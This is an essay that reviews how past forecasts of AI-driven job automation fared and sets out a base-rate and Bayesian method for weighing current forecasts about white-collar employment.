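The Oxford workshop's label for accountants suggests that its machine-learning researchers knew little about the job. Coelli and Borland suspect that technologists also overrate their own technology, and cite research in which surgeons exaggerated the effects of their treatments. Coelli and Borland, who are economists, also cite an argument that training in psychology or economics prepares people better for forecasting than training in physics or chemistry, where cause and effect are clearer. None of this evidence is about automation, and it can't explain why the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 underestimated what AI would do in code and mathematics, which they know well.

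Vague wording made the forecasts hard to learn from, though it did not make them wrong. In the mathematics behind their scores, Frey and Osborne distinguished the experts' labels from the truth about whether machines could do a job. They wrote that people could judge the truth only after machines had taken over the job, "at some indeterminate point in the future". By this rule, no evidence could prove a high score wrong, because machines might still take over the job later.

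Osborne and Frey had a reason to avoid dates. They recalled that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had wrongly predicted in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence would exist within three to eight years. Five years after their study, they praised the economist Herbert Simon for predicting in 1960, without saying when, that routine jobs would decline. A wide range of dates with probabilities would have been more useful than no dates, and would not have required them to pretend to know the year.

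Hinton did give a date, so his error was clear. In 2025 he still maintained that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*.

Many readers saw Frey and Osborne's 47 percent without the conditions attached to it. In a critique of the study's methods, the American Action Forum wrote that the study had projected job losses. Candelon and colleagues correctly describe the estimate as the share of jobs that were "potentially automatable", but then compare it with the 17 million jobs the US economy added over the next decade, as if the estimate had been a forecast of job losses. Hinton's and Gartner's forecasts, however, were as bold in the original as in press reports.

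### What nobody could have known in 2013

Frey and Osborne could have avoided some of their errors by comparing the classifier's scores for a few occupations with their own text and asking why they differed. The text contradicted the scores for cooks and software developers.

Gartner could have checked history before forecasting that machines would do a third of all jobs by 2025. For that to happen, machines would have had to take over work about eight times as fast as farming's share of American employment fell during the 20th century. Ignoring demand was also an avoidable mistake, as the case of the bank tellers shows.

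Frey and Osborne can't be blamed, however, for failing to foresee language models. Researchers published the neural network design behind these models only in 2017, and in 2013 no existing program suggested that learning to predict text would lead to competent essays and mathematical proofs. Still, Frey and Osborne sounded too certain. Their score of 0.038 for writers looks like near-certainty, but it held only if nobody made a major advance in AI.

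Forecasters also could not have known how the public would react to accidents. Frey and Osborne give two contrasting examples. In 1830 a locomotive killed a member of parliament at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, but people still adopted rail travel. Reports of the *Hindenburg* disaster in 1937 helped end airship travel. In 2013, forecasters had no good way to tell whether the public would accept driverless cars after a fatal crash or turn against them.

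### Who had the evidence to do better

Economists knew that earlier automation had not reduced total employment. When the University of Chicago's business school asked a panel of leading American economists about this in February 2014, 88 percent agreed, according to Autor. Almost half of the respondents to Pew's survey, which had closed a month earlier, expected a net loss of jobs. The economists were asked about the past and might have done no better on Pew's question, but Pew's respondents could have consulted the same historical record.

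The decline of clerical work was also predictable, and Simon predicted it in 1960. In 1965 the economic historian Robert Heilbroner wrote that machines threatened the office worker's "sorting, filing, checking, calculating, remembering, comparing, okaying skills". He was right about the kind of work, though several decades early for much of it. He also concluded that machines would gradually make human labour redundant, which had not happened sixty years later.

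For manual work, the best guide was Autor's comparison of fitting windscreens in a factory and replacing broken ones. Robots can fit windscreens in a car factory because every car arrives in the same position. To replace a broken windscreen, a repair firm sends a technician, who has to remove the old glass and prepare a frame that may be in any condition. Martin Ford had made a similar argument in 2009.

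Evidence that radiologists did more than read scans was available soon after Hinton spoke, and he could have learned this from any hospital. Gans, in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, quotes the five roles for people that he and his co-authors later listed in *Prediction Machines*: choosing images, using live images during medical procedures, interpreting the software's output, training the software on new equipment and overruling it.

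Pew questioned almost 1,900 people, so some were bound to be right by luck. It is fairer to judge forecasts by whether both the reasons and the conclusions have held up. Autor's argument about windscreens has held up, but his view that machines faced "immense" challenges in creativity and common sense has not, at least for work done in text.

A careful reader who combined the best arguments available in 2014 could have expected clerical jobs to shrink, most manual jobs to last another decade and total employment to hold up, but would have had much less reason to expect AI to do so much professional work so soon. The best clue to that was probably Frey and Osborne's own passage about programs that learn to write code.

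## How much weight to give today's forecasts

A forecast that AI will soon do much more office work deserves to be taken seriously, even when the predicted date seems too soon, but a forecast that a large share of office workers will lose their jobs by a particular year deserves far less weight. Most of the false alarms of the 2010s came from treating predictions that AI would do more work as proof that many people would lose their jobs.

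### The main forecasts

The best-known current forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In May 2025 he warned that AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push US unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The wording is a paraphrase in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), and the word "could" makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. The five years end in May 2030. Amodei repeated the forecast with the same range in January 2026, in an essay and at a conference in Davos, according to Fortune (2026). If the five years restarted then, they end in January 2031. He also wrote that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years.

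His later statements are less definite. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will do the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). He was drawing on the Jevons paradox, the 19th-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. A month later he argued that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. When Bloomberg asked him in 2026 whether his original forecast still stood, he said "I'm still the same order of concern" but gave no new figure (TelecomLive, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who keeps warning AI will wipe millions of*).

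Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, expects much less disruption in the short run. In July 2026 he wrote that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). His forecast is easier to score than Amodei's because it has a single date, although people could still argue about the cause of any rise.

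In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted "human-level performance on most if not all professional tasks" within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest, according to the computer scientist Cal Newport. The forecast is about what AI will be able to do, so it could prove right even if no lawyers lose their jobs. "Most if not all" also covers very different outcomes, from a system that can do 60 percent of professional tasks to one that can do all of them.

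The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, based on a survey of more than 1,000 employers, estimated that the world would gain 170 million jobs and lose 92 million by 2030, for reasons including ageing populations, climate policy and technology. It expected AI and data processing to create 11 million jobs and remove 9 million, but robots to remove 5 million more than they created. On these figures, machines threaten manual work more than office work, the opposite of Amodei's view. The Forum's 2020 report predicted that 85 million jobs would be lost and 97 million gained by 2025, but nobody has counted how many actually were.

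Seegmiller and his colleagues Huben Liu, Dimitris Papanikolaou and Lawrence Schmidt, who compared patents with job tasks back to 1850, agree with Amodei about the direction. Kellogg Insight reports that in their simulation of the next five to ten years, demand for white-collar workers fell relative to demand for blue-collar workers, and jobs requiring an average level of education did worst. The forecast is only about shares, so the number of blue-collar jobs could fall too. It draws on a pattern in their data since 1910. Occupations more exposed to new technology generally grew more slowly, but those with only a few exposed tasks grew faster because workers could concentrate on the rest of the job.

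Expert panels have made more cautious forecasts about adoption. In late 2025, the typical expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel expected Americans to use generative AI in 18 percent of their working hours by 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024.

| Forecaster | Made | What should happen | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs go; unemployment reaches 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 |
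| Suleyman | February 2026 | AI matches people on "most if not all" professional tasks | February to August 2027 |
| McCrory | July 2026 | AI causes no noticeable rise in unemployment | July 2027 |
| World Economic Forum | January 2025 | 170 million jobs gained and 92 million lost worldwide | 2030 |
| Liu and colleagues | 2025 | Demand for white-collar workers falls relative to blue-collar | About 2030 to 2035 |
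| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Late 2025 | AI assists 18% of US working hours | 2030 |

In *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's economists also work out what different rates of AI progress would do to the US economy by 2030, but they don't say how likely each rate is. In the "modest" scenario, AI matters about as much as the internet did. In the "substantial" one, it can do half of all knowledge work, and office workers' pay stops growing. In the "extreme" one, it does nearly all knowledge tasks without help, and the economy grows by about 15 percent a year.

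Even in the extreme scenario, employment in knowledge work falls by only about a fifth by 2030, and total unemployment reaches about 12 percent. That unemployment rate is near the bottom of Amodei's range, although the scenario assumes faster progress in AI than most forecasters expect. The model leaves out recessions and financial crises, which could make unemployment worse. It also leaves out highly capable robots, which is partly why manual workers do well in it.

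### How accurate forecasters have been

Over about twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he found that the average expert did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that a trend would continue. Events that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 percent of the time, and events they called certain failed to happen more than a quarter of the time. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

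In later tournaments, Tetlock found that some people, whom he called superforecasters, were consistently much more accurate. But most of their questions were about events no more than about a year away, so their success is weak evidence that anyone can forecast employment in 2035.

Forecasts about computers have a better record than those about other technologies. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had the list scored in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Fewer than half of the forecasts had come true on time, but about 80 percent of those about computers and communications had. Forecasters in those fields could extend long, steady trends, whereas nobody has a comparable trend for predicting how employers will respond to AI.

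Forecasts of human-level AI have been much worse. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 of them for *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts' dates were much like amateurs'. In 1965, Herbert Simon similarly predicted that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within 20 years, according to Chicago Booth Review.

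More recently, forecasters have underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters' good general record did not help them on this question.

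### Five steps for weighing a forecast

1. Work out whether the forecast is about capability, adoption or employment. If the forecaster moves from one to another, judge each step separately.
2. Start from a base rate. US unemployment has reached 10 percent in three periods since 1948: in 1982–83, in 2009 and in 2020. About one five-year period in five has therefore included such a month.
3. Adjust for how well the same method has worked before. If nobody has scored it, stay close to the base rate.
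4. Widen the range of dates in both directions. By his own estimate, Hinton was too early by a factor of about three, while the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 allowed 43 years for research mathematics and it took ten. A reasonable range might run from a third of the stated time to three times as long.
5. Write down in advance what would count as a miss.

The base rate for unemployment matters because all three periods were recessions. If unemployment reached 10 percent in 2029, Amodei would seem right, but an ordinary recession could have caused the rise. Confirming his forecast would require evidence that workers exposed to AI did much worse than others.

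The fourth step would turn Suleyman's 18 months into a range from August 2026 to August 2030. The factor of three is only a rule of thumb drawn from a few cases, and the mathematics forecast would have fallen outside it. But it usefully corrects a forecast whose earliest and latest dates are only six months apart.

Amodei's forecast is the hardest to judge because no official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs. One substitute is the number of people aged 22 to 25 working in the occupations most exposed to AI, which fell by about 11 percent between 2022 and 2026 in the Stanford payroll study. At that pace it would take more than twenty years to fall by half, so the decline would have to become several times faster to meet the 2030 date. If the number has fallen by less than half by May 2030 and unemployment is below 10 percent, it would be fair to call the forecast wrong.

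Anthropic's researchers proposed a way to check sooner, by watching unemployment in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. A rise from 3 to 6 percent would match the doubling of the national rate in the financial crisis and would show up clearly in their data. It had not happened by March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Like other unemployment figures, this measure would miss graduates who never find a first job. Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which of their scenarios is under way, though other economic shocks could hide the early signs, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

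### What a high-risk label is worth

Suppose a new study uses a method like Frey and Osborne's and gives an occupation a high risk score. How likely is that occupation to lose at least a quarter of its jobs over the next ten years?

Handel found that about 15 percent of occupations shrank this fast between 1999 and 2018, so that is the base rate. The occupations that Broady and colleagues followed from 2019 to 2024 give a rough idea of how much to adjust it for an occupation labeled high-risk.

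| Frey and Osborne's rating | Occupations | Lost a quarter or more of their jobs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 36 | 7 | 19% |
| Medium risk | 18 | 4 | 22% |
| Low risk | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 70 | 11 | 16% |

The risk label separated low-risk occupations from the rest, but not high-risk occupations from medium-risk ones. One of the four medium-risk occupations counted, advertising sales agents, barely qualifies because its loss rounds to 25 percent. Without it, the medium-risk share would be 17 percent, still close to the high-risk share.

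Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. It uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (share of big losers rated high risk / share of other occupations rated high risk)

Of the 11 occupations that lost at least a quarter of their jobs, 7 (64 percent) had a high-risk rating, compared with 29 of the other 59 (49 percent). The rating was therefore 1.3 times as common among occupations with large losses. Applying that ratio, a high-risk rating would raise a 15 percent probability of such a loss to about 19 percent (odds of 0.18 multiplied by 1.3 give 0.23).

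A high-risk label should therefore raise the estimate by only about four percentage points, and even that may be too much. If the label had no predictive value, there would still be about a 29 percent chance that at least 7 of the 11 occupations with big job losses were in the high-risk group. If two of those seven had lost slightly less than a quarter of their jobs, the multiplier would have been 1.1 instead of 1.3.

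A low-risk label looks more informative. If the ratings had no predictive value, all 11 big losers would have fallen outside the low-risk group only about 4 percent of the time. But 16 occupations are too few to show that a low-risk job can't collapse. A reader might reasonably lower the estimate for such a job from 15 percent to between 5 and 10 percent.

The kind of work an occupation involved would have predicted job losses better than the high-risk label did. Among the high-risk occupations, 3 of the 7 clerical ones lost at least a quarter of their jobs, compared with 4 of the 22 that consist mainly of physical work or running machines. Seven occupations is a very small sample, but the result agrees with the wider evidence that clerical work has declined most.

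The sample is also unrepresentative because it omits most of the largest clerical jobs. The pandemic probably caused some of the large losses. Those losses happened over five years, while the base rate covers ten, so the calculation depends on the label being equally informative over both periods. For a job with millions of workers, the starting estimate should be well below 15 percent, because steep declines are less common in large occupations.

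The result is best treated as a rough guide to the size of the effect. Learning that an occupation is "at high risk of automation" should make a reader slightly more worried about it, but many readers of the 47 percent figure became much more worried.

### Whether AI has broken the pattern

All of this assumes that the next decade will resemble the last few, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Forecasters in the 2010s had in mind machines that each did one kind of thing, so a worker who lost a job to one could look for work it couldn't do. Amodei argues that AI is becoming a "general labor substitute for humans". If he is right, a bookkeeper who retrains as a paralegal may find that the same system can already do her new job.

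He also thinks AI is moving faster than earlier technologies. The Jevons paradox can protect workers only if customers have time to find new uses for cheaper services and firms have time to hire people to provide them. A sudden change could put many people out of work even if demand eventually recovered.

Recent experience is also a reason to distrust cautious forecasts. Experts expected software to learn mathematics, coding and essay-writing later than it did, so anyone who discounted every bold claim about AI because earlier ones had failed would have been wrong about all three.

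Finally, a base rate can't predict something that has never happened. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew throughout the 19th century, even as railways and steam engines spread. An analyst in 1910 could have concluded from a hundred years of data that machines create work for horses. By 1960 the number of horses and mules had fallen by almost 90% from its peak, because tractors and trucks could do nearly all the work that horses had done for farmers and hauliers.

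Much of this is right about capability. The record of the 2010s gives no reason to assume AI will progress slowly on screen-based work, and the range of forecast dates should include early ones. Robots are different, because forecasters have more often expected too much of them.

The objection is weaker for employment, because Gartner's and Hinton's mistakes were mostly about what happens after a machine can do a task. Better AI may speed up that process, but it doesn't make it instant. Horses took about forty years to disappear from most farms, even though they couldn't retrain for other work.

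However, the reply fails if AI can also do the remaining tasks, because growing demand then creates no work for people. McCrory reports that there is no occupation in O\*NET in which people use Claude for every task, which suggests that AI has not reached this point. But his evidence covers only current use, and AI may be able to do tasks that nobody has yet given it. He also accepts that standard economic models allow for explosive change if AI begins to automate innovation.

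A reader can include this possibility in the estimate instead of choosing between the two views. In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed 10,980 Americans, and about 10 percent gave answers in line with its extreme scenario. The public has no special knowledge of the subject, but 10 percent will do as an illustration. Suppose that in such a world 80 percent of high-risk occupations would lose at least a quarter of their jobs within ten years, and that otherwise the figure is 19 percent:

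0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 19% = 25%

The small chance of a break adds six percentage points to the estimate, more than the high-risk label did. Someone who puts the chance of a break at 50 percent would get an estimate of about 50 percent. So people who disagree about today's forecasts may agree about everything that happened in the 2010s and disagree only about how likely a break is. The old forecasts can't resolve that disagreement, because none of them was tested against a system that could do most office tasks.

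Governments can prepare without knowing whether Amodei or McCrory is right. In its policy framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed different measures for unemployment of about 5 percent and about 10 percent, such as longer unemployment benefits at the higher level. The company wrote that it could not forecast AI's capabilities with confidence "even a few years from now", which is hard to reconcile with its chief executive's five-year forecast. But planning for both levels makes sense given that uncertainty, and a government can repair its unemployment insurance system now.
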